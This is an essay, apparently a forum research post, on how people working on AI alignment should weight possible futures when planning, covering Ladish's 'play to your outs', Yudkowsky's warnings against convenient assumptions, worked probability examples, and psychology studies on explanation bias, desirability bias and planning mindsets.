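A LessWrong commenter asked Ladish why he didn't condition on failure instead, since the failing worlds are the ones that need help. They added that assuming success gives the most weight to worlds where P(doom) is lowest, which hardly need help. They suggested it would be better to multiply the probability that advanced AI arrives in a given year by p × (1 − p), where p is P(doom) if it arrives that year.

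Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and P(doom) is 80% if it arrives early and 20% if it arrives late. Someone who assumes success will put 20% of her planning into early arrival and 80% into late arrival. Someone who assumes failure will do the opposite. The commenter's rule gives both scenarios the same weight, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so someone following it should divide her planning equally between them.

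The rule gives more weight to years in which the outcome is less certain. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when P(doom) is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and just under 0.01 when it is 99%. This factor is also the slope of the logistic success curve, so the rule is exact only if the same effort would move humanity equally far along that curve in any year. The commenter listed several reasons why it might not, such as that a person may understand the near future better or that few others may be preparing for it.

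Yonatan Cale objected to using medians at all. Cale argued that if a new pandemic has a 10% chance of being extremely lethal, people should prepare for more than one outcome rather than ignore the risk or assume that everyone will die. One reply on LessWrong was that people need to choose some timescale to make decisions about health, money and skills. Jackson Wagner, who recommended planning for the futures where humanity barely survives, thought that decisions about retirement savings or children follow a different logic from decisions about research.

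Wagner's advice doesn't produce a single future to plan for either. Another commenter pointed out that which futures could still go either way depends on what a person is considering doing and on what everyone else will do. Someone else warned that people may adjust these calculations until they reach a comfortable answer, without quite noticing that they are doing so.

### Assuming that one's plan works

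Ladish took his 2022 slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering, after Eli Rose pointed out the parallel to him. A player who is slightly behind can try to limit her losses. If she is far behind, limiting losses nearly always fails, so she has to work out which cards could still win the game and play as though she will draw one of them.

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish rejects assuming that some unlikely clever scheme will work. He expects that playing to one's outs will often mean looking for them, for example by searching for alignment strategies or recruiting very talented people. He distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several such things, and he thinks it is legitimate to start work on one even if the others seem unlikely to come together in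 time.

A researcher can plan around an assumption if every route to success requires it, but not if only her favorite plan does. Suppose humanity can survive only with both a working alignment method and a delay of several years. A researcher developing the method can plan as if the delay will happen, because her work is useless otherwise. If humanity could also survive without a delay, the same assumption would lead her to overlook research that helps in that case.

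Even when a step is necessary, she needs to remember how likely it is. Suppose the delay has a 10% chance of happening, the method has a 40% chance of working, and neither affects the other. Raising the method's chance by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the chance of survival, while raising the delay's chance by one point adds 0.4. If she takes the delay for granted, she won't notice that a point of progress on it adds four times as much.

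Several commenters thought the card game was misleading, because players know what is in their decks. In reality, people don't know all their outs, and an apparent out may not be one. Joe Collman suggested that anyone adopting the slogan first imagine somebody screaming this at them until they have fully absorbed it. He worried that bad plans can look rational to a person who assumes there is no other way to win. She can make that assumption without meaning to, just by forgetting that other people may have approaches she hasn't heard of.

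For example, a drastic campaign might add two percentage points to the chance of survival but halve the chance that anything else works. A campaigner who believes nothing else can work would expect to gain two points. But if other people's efforts together have a 5% chance of working, the campaign also takes away 2.5 points, so it lowers the chance of survival overall.

Ladish replied that outs are hard to find whatever slogan people use. He said he didn't currently know of any, but was working on things that one might require. He worried more about people giving up on making plans than about people making dangerous ones. Collman answered that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out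 badly.

Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for many people at once. A card player plays her hand alone, but a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership might well get in one another's way.

People still use the slogan. *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, from August 2026, defends work on genetic engineering to produce more intelligent children, who might later solve problems that defeat today's researchers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) The author concedes that this work is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but calls it one of humanity's few outs.

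The author does, however, allow for the chance that AGI comes early. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and the work would bring humanity to safety in 40 years instead of 50. The work then lowers the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points, the probability that AGI arrives between those dates. If the yearly chance is 10%, the benefit falls to about 1 percentage point.

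Someone who assumed that AGI had not arrived by year 40, because her work could matter only in that case, would get very different figures. She would calculate a benefit of 40% at the slower rate and 65% at the faster one, so her 40-year project would look better the sooner she expected AGI.

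## The case for planning in the world one believes in

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people who plan around convenient assumptions have stopped planning for the real world. He wants them to work out what is most likely to happen, however bad it is, and look for ways to improve their chances in that situation. He made this case through two fictional characters in 2017, and in his own voice in the April 2022 post that proposed dying with dignity.

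### Amber's way out

In MIRI's dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that wants to send out drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poorly developed markets. Coral, who understands computer security, tells her the project is doomed because its head, Mr. Topaz, doesn't worry about people tricking the drones into giving away money. Amber keeps looking for a way around this. She suggests that Mr. Topaz might listen if Coral is polite, that the investors could get him to appoint a special adviser, or that his engineers could add security in a couple of weeks. She also suggests that careful companies might work so cleanly that they finish before careless ones, and that her friends in venture capital might know how to find a better executive for a rival company. Coral gives reasons for rejecting all five suggestions.

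Amber then wonders whether to assume that everything Coral has told her is false, since she is unlikely to win otherwise. When Coral asks whether she often says this, Amber replies that she does whenever winning seems unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone making one such unlikely assumption in a lifetime. Doing it more than once is "sheer madness", she says, because the assumptions would soon reduce the probability of the world Amber imagines to almost nothing.

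Amber is right that she can ignore worlds where nothing she does will matter. But if everything Coral has told her is false, security is easy and Mr. Topaz will probably manage without her. She is most likely to make a difference if Coral is right about the danger but wrong about something narrower, such as how hard it is to find an executive who understands security. Amber's assumption that Coral is wrong about everything excludes that case, so it fails even as a way to focus on worlds where she can make a difference.

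### Being ready for an unexpected opening

In the 2022 post, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone will die anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky answers that a person who plans on a false assumption has mentally moved out of reality. The questioner tries again, arguing that all of humanity's expected value lies in the worlds where the scheme turns out to be feasible. (Ladish rejected such bets too.)

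In his main reply, Yudkowsky says he expects people in the worlds that survive to have faced how bad things were and done what they could, until something turned out easier than expected. He calls this a miracle, meaning only that their picture of the situation was wrong in a helpful way. Nobody can predict the surprise, so a person who has staked everything on one particular miracle will probably be unprepared for the one that comes. In 2021, for example, he wanted a team of trusted researchers who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. He thought people would plausibly need such a team to take advantage of any welcome surprise.

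Suppose the pessimists could be wrong in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.2%. One group prepares for just one of them and would have a 50% chance of securing survival if that one were real, so it adds 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chances. Another group builds general skills that would give it only a 5% chance whichever of the 20 were real, so it adds 5% of 4%, or 0.2 points. But if one of the ways accounted for half of the 4%, a group that specialized in it, with the same 50% chance of success, would add 1 point.

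General preparation is better when nobody can tell where good news might come from. Yudkowsky believes humanity is in this situation, but he can't show it from experience because there is no record of civilizations that survived advanced AI. He also expects most surprises to be bad, as they are for rocket engineers, which lowers the value of both kinds of preparation.

If he is right about the openings, his argument is a strong reason not to assume that one's own plan works. It is also a problem for people who condition on impact, because they set aside the worlds that look hopeless, where a favorable surprise would have to occur. How much this matters depends on how pessimistic they are. The researcher with the one-year grant puts 35% on the hopeless world. If there is a 2% chance that she has misjudged it, she is ignoring 0.7 percentage points of probability, which is small next to the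 15 points she keeps. With the same 2% chance of error, a person who puts 99% on the hopeless world and 1% on a world where she can help would be ignoring about 2 points and keeping 1.

Someone who weights by impact can list "it looks hopeless, but I have made a mistake" as a separate possible world. She still has to estimate how much she could do in that world without knowing what the mistake is.

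### How assumptions add up

Yudkowsky also complains that assuming away unpleasant facts becomes a habit. People who do it once soon meet another unpleasant fact and assume that away too, and they rarely notice how often they do it.

Suppose Amber gives each of her five hopes a 20% chance of being true, and suppose they are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the odds of the others. If her plan relies on one of them, the chance that the plan fits the world is 20%. If it relies on two, the chance is 4%, and if it relies on all five, it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. That is about one in 3,000, although she never accepted a hope with odds worse than one in five.

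Amber's hopes are probably not independent, because they all depend on how hard security is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Coral exaggerates the difficulty. If she does, each hope has an 80% chance of being true, and if she doesn't, each has a 5% chance. Each hope is still 20% likely on its own, but the probability that they are all true is much higher than it would be if they were independent.

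| Number of hopes assumed true | Probability if independent | Probability if all depend on Coral's being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 7% |

Most of the drop in probability now comes from the first assumption. Once Amber has assumed that one hope is true, it is fairly likely that Coral exaggerates, so assuming the remaining hopes lowers the probability only a little. The final probability is about 200 times higher than before, but Amber would still be planning for a future that she thinks is 93% likely not to happen.

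People who choose assumptions one at a time, for convenience, can also easily end up with assumptions that contradict each other. An alignment researcher might assume in spring that investors will lose interest in AI, which would give her more time, and in autumn that AI companies will have plenty of money to spend on her research. If the two can't both be true, the world she is planning for has a probability of zero.

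Yudkowsky himself warned in 2016 against multiplying probabilities as if they were independent, calling this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, or about 2% overall. By the time Trump had cleared four, these figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Silver should have estimated Trump's chance at each hurdle assuming he had already cleared the earlier ones.

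Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people at death for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. According to Yudkowsky, people find this hard because they revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. Someone using his accumulation argument could make the same error and exaggerate how fast Amber's probability shrinks.

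A written record would solve much of the problem. Suppose one plan needs all five of Amber's assumptions to be true and would then add 20 percentage points to the chance that the drones are secure, while a second plan needs only the first assumption and would add 0.1 points. If Amber has lost count of her assumptions, she will compare 20 with 0.1. If she has recorded them as independent, she will value the first plan at 0.006 points and the second at 0.02. But if they are related as in the table, the first plan is worth 1.3 points, far more than the second. She therefore has to record how likely each assumption is given the ones before it, rather than how likely it is on its own.

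In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky writes that if there were a good expected-value argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. Nothing in expected-value arithmetic sets this limit. Five independent assumptions with a probability of 20% each are jointly about as likely as one with a probability of 0.03%, so a person who accurately tracks the combined probability can make several. His limit makes more sense as a rule for people who don't track it, and he thinks that includes nearly everyone who reasons this way.

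Conditioning on impact assumes only that one's work can matter, but it can turn into the same habit. Suppose the researcher with the grant gets bad news that makes four fifths of her in-between case hopeless. If she discards those worlds too and carries on as before, she is planning for a 3% chance while still thinking of it as 15%. To avoid this, she needs to return to her full list of worlds whenever the news changes. Someone who weights by impact does this as part of the method, but she has to look at the total as well as the weights.

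### Plans that look 40% likely

Yudkowsky also thinks plans for aligning AI are much less likely to work than they appear. If a plan seemed certain to succeed in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If it seemed 40% likely, he would give it 0%, by which he seems to mean a very small chance. He compares the problem to building rockets or securing computers, where many things can go wrong in ways the designers didn't imagine. He expects alignment to be worse, partly because people can't fully test their methods before they have to rely on them.

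This correction can change which plan is best. Suppose one plan looks certain to add 1 percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, and another looks 40% likely to add 10. At face value, the plans are worth 1 and 4 points. If the true probabilities are 50% and 1%, they are worth 0.5 and 0.1 points. A person who assumes that the second plan works will never make the correction. Someone who conditions on impact or weights by it can make the correction, but neither method includes a step for it.

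Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost every alignment project, including any that Yudkowsky himself might favor. It can apply only to first impressions, because a researcher who has already lowered her estimate to 40% after studying similar failures has no reason to lower it again to zero. Yudkowsky gives no figures for how often promising plans fail in comparable fields. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* provides a little informal evidence from three junior alignment researchers playing a puzzle game. They made nine assumptions because they saw no other way to win, rated nearly all of them about 70% likely, and were wrong every time.

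### The damage from desperate schemes

A plan that fails may also leave everyone worse off. Yudkowsky thinks that desperate schemes are usually harmful because the people who invent them answer every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, so serious flaws survive. The schemes also draw money and talent away from work that might help on the mainline.

One of his examples is lying about how much hope there is to keep people calm and raise money. If an unexpected opening appeared, the liars would need others to cooperate, but nobody would have a reason to believe them. Like the campaigner who believed that nothing else could work, a person who assumes that her scheme works will see the money but not the loss of trust.

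Anyone who weights by impact, or who conditions on it and counts harm as a kind of impact, would include the loss if she thought of it. Yudkowsky doubts that everyone would. He says that if someone proposes robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor, some people will think without prompting about the chance of getting caught, the cost of insurance, and what would happen if others did the same. Other people count only the help to the poor as a consequence and see the rest, if they are aware of it, as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. He advises them to stop calculating expected values and ask informally whether an action is good or bad.

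This is his most direct challenge to weighting as advice for the general public. The formula can handle any harm a person enters, but the result will be wrong if she leaves out the indirect effects. Careful planners can ask critics to list the ways a project might backfire, but people who feel desperate may be the least willing to do this.

### Research that helps only if the optimists are right

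Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made a related complaint in a comment on Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He said that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was making unrealistically optimistic assumptions. One was that the first AI systems capable of deciding humanity's future would be safe by default. Another was that an AI's good behavior would carry over to new situations as well as its abilities did. If MIRI's expectations were correct, research that relied on such assumptions couldn't be useful.

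Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, each of which, if it succeeded, would help a great deal in the world he expected. He accepted that most would fail. Many researchers were instead choosing projects that were more likely to succeed but would be useful only in an unlikely world.

In an expected-value calculation, the two kinds of long shot count the same way. Suppose one project has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of being useful if it does, while another has a 30% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being useful if it does. The first has a 1.8% chance of being both successful and useful, and the second has a 1.5% chance, so neither is much better. If the second project relies on another independent assumption with a probability of 5%, its chance falls to less than 0.1%. Bensinger made the same point when he wrote that freely making several such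 assumptions dooms the research.

There are two other reasons to prefer the first project. One is that researchers can often see when a method fails, whereas a false assumption about the first very powerful systems may not come to light until somebody builds one. The other is that few people were working on it. Bensinger thought that in principle some effort should go into both projects, but that almost all of it was going into research that relied on optimistic assumptions. The second reason concerns where the next researcher should go, and someone who weights by impact could accept it without changing her method.

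Bensinger's advice does depend on MIRI's view of the mainline, however. A researcher who thinks the first powerful systems are 60% likely to be safe by default is planning for the world she expects when she relies on that safety. She and Bensinger could follow the same rule and choose opposite projects. Planning on the mainline keeps a person's work consistent with her beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

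### Wishful estimates of leverage

People who weight by impact can accept most of Yudkowsky's arguments and still deny that the arguments apply to them. They don't assume that a scheme will work or that an unwelcome fact is false. If they give a world a credence of 1%, they keep it at 1%, and they give that world a large share of the plan only if they could do far more there than elsewhere.

They can also point out that Yudkowsky does something similar. He writes that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought humanity's chances were around 50%, because effort made more difference then. He discourages people from panicking in public because it would weaken their position if an unexpected hope appeared. He expects catastrophe even if people follow this advice, so nearly all the good it could do lies in worlds he considers very unlikely. He therefore considers where effort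 might matter, though he refuses to guess what the unexpected hope will be.

Yudkowsky could answer that honest credences are not enough, because the planning weights also depend on estimates of impact. Suppose a researcher puts 90% on a grim world and 10% on a comfortable one, and her work would do three times as much good in the comfortable world. The planning weights are then 75% and 25%. If wishful thinking leads her to believe that her work would do 30 times as much good there, the weights become 23% and 77%. She now spends most of her time on the comfortable world, just as she would if she had greatly exaggerated its probability, but she doesn't appear to be ignoring the odds because her stated credence is still 10%.

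Such a mistake is also hard to discover. People can check probability forecasts against what happens, but they can't check an estimate of leverage this way because they never see what would have happened without the person's work. A researcher can therefore overestimate her leverage for her whole career.

She can limit the damage by working out how large the error would have to be to change her plan. In this example, the two worlds get equal weight if her work does nine times as much good in the comfortable one. If she can't explain to a skeptical colleague why the ratio should be higher than nine, she should give more of her time to the grim world. People who plan on the mainline need this check too. They have fewer worlds to consider, but they still have to estimate which projects would help in the one they expect, and they can be just as hopeful about their favorite project.

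## Whether reweighting distorts beliefs

Yudkowsky expects that most people who give a world a credence of 20% and a planning weight of 75% will forget the 20%. Whether he is right depends partly on how different the two numbers really are, and partly on how months of planning for one scenario affect a person's beliefs. There is some evidence from psychology on the second point.

### One world, two numbers

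Suppose an alignment researcher is unsure whether AI companies will use outside research. She gives credence 0.8 to a closed world, where the companies have settled on their methods and ignore nearly everything she publishes, and 0.2 to an open world, where they are still looking for ideas and her work would do 12 times as much good. Credence times leverage is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the closed world and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for the open one, so her planning weights are 25% and 75%.

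The weights sum to one, as probabilities do, but they make bad forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. If this researcher is well calibrated and faces 100 unrelated questions like this one, the less likely answer will be right about 20 times. If she reported her planning weights as forecasts, she would call that answer 75% likely every time.

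Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 20% of the time, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 75% scores 0.46. If she acted on the 75% forecast and paid $75 for a ticket worth $100 in the open world and nothing otherwise, she would lose $55 on average.

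Planning weights also respond to news differently. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds of one world against another by how many times likelier the evidence was in the first world than in the second. Suppose a company invites outside researchers to submit ideas, and she thinks this had a 60% chance in the open world and a 20% chance in the closed one. The odds on the open world triple, from 1:4 to 3:4, and her credence in it rises from 20% to 43%. If she recalculates her planning weight from the new credence, it rises from 75% to 90%. Applying Bayes' rule directly to the old weights gives the same answer, since tripling odds of 3:1 gives 9:1.

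The shortcut worked because the invitation didn't change how much good she could do in either world. Suppose she had instead learned that a company had hired 50 people to do the research she was planning, and that this was again 60% likely in the open world and 20% likely in the other. Her credence in the open world would still rise to 43%, but her leverage there might fall from 12 to 3. Her planning weight for the open world should then be 69%, slightly lower than before the news, even though that world is now more than twice as likely. Applying Bayes' rule to the old weights would still give 90%.

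She could have avoided the discrepancy by dividing the open world in advance into a version with the 50 rivals and a version without them. If worlds are described in enough detail, each description includes her leverage in that world, so no news can change it. Real scenarios are much less detailed, so it is safer to update the credences and then recalculate the weights.

### Where the line blurs

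The best argument that credences and planning weights are not so different starts from the fact that no one could work out the researcher's credences just from the projects she chose. Her decision depends only on the product of credence and leverage, so she would choose the same projects if she thought the open world was 75% likely and rescaled her estimates of each project's effect to keep that product the same.

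Savage's theory derives a unique set of probabilities from a person's choices, but it assumes that certain prizes are worth the same to her in every state of the world. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that without this assumption, many combinations of probabilities and values fit the same choices.

In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen, and a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 100 and one that pays $1 if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the two rates are equally likely. But an observer who assumes that a yen is worth the same to her in both cases will see her treat 100 yen at the first rate as equal to 150 yen at the second, and will conclude that she gives the first rate a probability of 60%. No one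 can tell from her choices between the tickets which assumption is right.

Bets on AI have this problem when the bettor intends to do good with the money. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi points out that a dollar is worth more to a utilitarian in worlds where she has more leverage over the future. Suppose the researcher spends all her spare money on alignment work, and each dollar does 12 times as much good in the open world. Then $75 is a fair price for her $100 ticket after all, because a 20% chance of gaining $25 that does 12 times as much good balances an 80% chance of losing $75. She would lose money on average but do no less good. This only works if the bet pays out while she can still use the money, and a bet on whether alignment was solvable would probably pay out too late.

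Matolcsi separates credence from leverage by imagining a prize whose value doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. He asks whether he would rather have a happy planet appear far away if an event occurs or if a random number generator gives a result with a known probability. The researcher's leverage doesn't affect the planet's value, so she should be indifferent when the known probability equals her credence of 20%. Matolcsi finds this definition of credence useful for everyday questions, including rain and AI timelines. He thinks it doesn't work for questions such as whether people live in a simulation, since it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation.

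Wei Dai goes further in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, leaning toward the view that all possible worlds are real and that a probability measures how much a person cares about each of them. On the usual view, only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. Dai reasons that the probabilities a person starts with, before observing anything, seem arbitrary on every interpretation, and that arbitrary values are easier to accept than arbitrary beliefs. If he is right, a credence already measures how much a world should count in decisions, much like a planning weight.

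A commenter objected that people could then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes their way. Dai replied that hardly anyone has such values, and that even someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all her money into lottery tickets. He thinks wishful thinking comes from a flaw in the brain, which rewards people for expecting good things even when they have reasoned badly.

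Even on Dai's view, how much the researcher cares about a world differs from how much leverage she has in it. She can care equally about the open world whatever she is deciding, but the planning weight she gives it depends on the options she is comparing. That weight can also fall because someone else has hired 50 people, which is no reason to care less about what happens there.

### Forecasts have a track record

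The most practical difference between forecasts and planning weights is that people can check forecasts against results. Cold Takes' *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making decisions with explicit probabilities, argues that stating probabilities separates disagreements about how the world is from disagreements about what people care about, and lets everyone see over time who has made good predictions. Planning weights mix the two kinds of disagreement together again. If two colleagues give the open world weights of 75% and 40%, they may disagree about how AI companies behave, or one may have skills that are more useful there.

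We may never learn how hard alignment was, or may learn it too late to help. But the researcher can forecast smaller questions that bear on it, such as whether a company will adopt an outside technique this year, or whether a method that worked on one model will work on the next. If her credences drift toward her planning weights, she may notice that things she calls 75% likely happen less often than that.

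### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

People who explain how something might happen tend to become more confident that it will. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as joining the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still rated it as more likely afterwards.

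Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed that people explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and considering how well it fits the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Conditioning on impact is such a task, and a researcher may do this for years.

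Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, measured the effect in three experiments and tested a remedy. In the first, 307 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, whose answers on a test of risk-taking showed no pattern. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others explained why they might make worse ones, and a control group did math problems. All the students estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success on a scale from −1 to 1. The average estimate was 0.32 in the control group, 0.65 among students who had explained why risk-takers might be better, and −0.17 among those who had explained why they might be worse.

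The third experiment is closer to forecasting. In the early part of the 1993 baseball season, 115 volunteers who followed the sport read scouting reports on the seven teams in a division. Most of them then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and explained how it had happened. Some went on to explain a win by another team. The participants gave these average probabilities that the Expos would really win:

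| What participants explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos win | 68.6% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45.3% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51.4% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team they chose | 45.1% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64.5% |

A single explanation raised the estimate by nearly 23 percentage points, and explaining a plausible alternative removed most or all of the increase. Explaining how the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well, might win made little difference. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a plausible alternative reminds people that the outcome is hard to predict, so they consider other possibilities too. In their second experiment, with 548 students and a fictional football game, explaining a win by the same team with a different margin was enough.

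The researcher with the one-year grant, who gave the in-between case a credence of 15%, can use the baseball result to estimate how far her own beliefs might move. The odds on the Expos rose by a factor of about 2.6, and if planning for the in-between case had the same effect on her, her credence in it would rise to 31%. This is only an illustration, because the volunteers were thinking about a team's win rather than planning a project, gave their estimates shortly after writing their explanations, and had not recorded an earlier estimate to compare them with. But she would be thinking about her scenario for much longer, and Hirt and Markman cite an earlier experiment in which people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

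A distorted credence does more damage if the person then multiplies it by leverage. In the two-world example, suppose the researcher comes to treat her planning weight of 75% as her credence in the open world. When she next calculates her weights, she multiplies by 12 again and gets 97%. She has now counted her leverage twice and will hardly prepare for the closed world, although it is no less likely than before.

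People who plan on the mainline are open to the same bias. In the firefighter experiment, students' estimates moved at least as far when they explained the relationship they were less inclined to believe as when they explained the one they already favored. Someone who spends years working out how AI will cause a catastrophe may therefore become too confident that it will. Weighting by impact offers some protection because it requires a person to keep several worlds in mind, but a planner who thinks in detail only about the world with the most weight will lose most of that protection.

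Later work supports parts of this account. In two experiments, Sieck and colleagues (2007) found that people were less overconfident when they evaluated each possible answer independently. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe a related bias, prediction inflation, in which people overestimate how likely an outcome is under a stated condition. An alignment researcher might do this when she estimates how likely her project is to work if companies are open to outside ideas. In more recent research on explanations, Tešić and Hahn treat it as well established that explaining an event increases confidence in it.

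The remedy takes little enough effort to be worth trying. Before each revision of her credences, a researcher who has been planning for the in-between case could write a page on how alignment might turn out to be easy and another on how it might turn out to be hopeless. The result for the Marlins suggests that she should choose the most believable version of each. Expertise may also help. In the baseball experiment, among people who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.41), though that group had only about 20 people.

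### Wanting an outcome has less effect on its probability

The psychological evidence gives less support to the idea that people believe in a scenario because they want it to be true. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed experiments on this desirability bias. They included only studies in which the experimenters varied how desirable an outcome was and the participants had no control over it. When people have no control, as with a coin toss, wanting an outcome gives them no reason to think it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win may train harder, so it can be reasonable for her to raise her estimate.

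Many of the experiments used packs of cards. In one from 1951, children drew from packs in which one card in ten had a picture on it. When a picture would win them a point, almost half expected to draw one, and when it would lose them a point, none did. Adults showed a much smaller difference. In a 1953 version, 61% of undergraduates predicted a marked card when it would win them points and 48% did when it would lose them points, averaged over packs with different numbers of marked cards.

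Krizan and Windschitl combined the results and found that the effect of desirability depended heavily on how experimenters asked the question. In games of chance, the odds that adults would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable, across 12 samples with 841 people. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise predict the outcome half the time would predict it 69% of the time. But when people stated how likely the outcome was, desirability had no overall effect. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, across nine samples with 286 people. In some of these studies, people gave slightly lower probabilities to the outcome that would earn them money.

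For more realistic events, the average effect on stated likelihoods was 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. That average came from only five samples with 409 people, and the results varied a good deal. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five more experiments on why desirability affects predictions and stated probabilities differently. The results support the idea of biased guessing, in which people who have to name one outcome, and have little reason to expect one over the other, tend to name the one they want without necessarily thinking it is more likely.

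These findings give alignment researchers a reason to write down probabilities. Hope seems less likely to bias an answer to "How likely are companies to adopt outside research?" than an answer to "Will companies adopt outside research?" Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people may also restrain their optimism when they expect someone to check their answers. In the card studies, however, asking or paying people to be accurate reduced the effect on predictions only slightly, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

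Wishful thinking may also be a bigger problem in alignment than in games of chance, because everyone can see how many cards are in the pack, while the evidence about alignment is much easier to interpret in different ways. Massey and colleagues (2011) suggest that experience may make people better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic, since detailed knowledge also helps them justify the predictions they prefer. If so, experts may be no less prone to wishful thinking than beginners.

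### Planning and optimism about one's own work

People seem to think about a goal differently once they have chosen it. Psychologists say that someone weighing up a goal is in a deliberative mindset, and someone planning how to reach it is in an implemental mindset. They can produce the first by asking people to list the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal, and the second by asking them to plan the steps.

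In *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) found that people who deliberated were in a worse mood, thought less well of themselves and saw themselves as more at risk than people who planned. The researchers suggest that people are fairly realistic when they set goals and become more positive when they carry them out. This could be useful, since doubts help most before a decision and may only slow a person down after it. Part of the difference may come from deliberation making people gloomier rather than planning making them too hopeful.

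Later experiments found related effects, but not in every case. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) report that people in a planning mindset judge their own risks more optimistically, and that the effect depends on how controllable the risk is. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, Brandstätter, Giesinger and colleagues (2015) found that, among 151 people, those in a planning mindset expected to finish personal projects sooner. In a second study of 78 people who had to return a report, the effect appeared only among those with little motivation to return it.

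Separate research concerns the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence events that one can't. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, a meta-analysis of 27 samples, found that people who thought they had more control over a bad event were more inclined to think it would happen to others rather than to them. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that feeling in control causes the optimism.

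Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants that letting people choose, for example between identical lottery tickets, rarely made them feel more likely to get what they wanted. Psychologists had long believed that choice alone created this illusion of control. When choosing did have the effect, it was because some participants already believed the identical options were different. This is by far the largest set of experiments discussed here, and it counts against the idea that choosing a scenario to work on would by itself make a researcher feel more powerful. The experiments didn't test planning, so they don't rule out that planning has this effect.

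If planning makes alignment researchers too optimistic, the error will probably affect their estimates of leverage more than their credences. A researcher has some control over whether her project succeeds but none over whether companies were already open to outside ideas, and the mindset studies mostly concern people's views of themselves and their own goals. It would make sense for her to estimate her credences and her leverage before she commits to a project, and to set aside time to deliberate before she revises them.

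### No test on alignment researchers

None of these experiments involved alignment researchers or people who had chosen to work on an unlikely scenario because they could do more good there. The participants were mostly students and volunteers who spent less than an hour on the task and had little to gain or lose from their answers. An alignment researcher has more knowledge and more time to notice a mistake, but her salary, reputation and relationships with colleagues depend on her scenario.

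A survey could not show whether working on a scenario makes people believe in it more. If people who work on the in-between case had a high credence in it, their work might have raised that credence, or they might have chosen the work because they already believed in it. Researchers would need an experiment. They could ask alignment researchers for their credences in several scenarios, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would spend a few days planning for a scenario they considered unlikely, the second would do the same and then explain a plausible alternative, and the third would do neither. If credence in the planned-for scenario rose over the following month in the first group but not the second, that would directly support Yudkowsky's worry and the use of explaining alternatives as a remedy.

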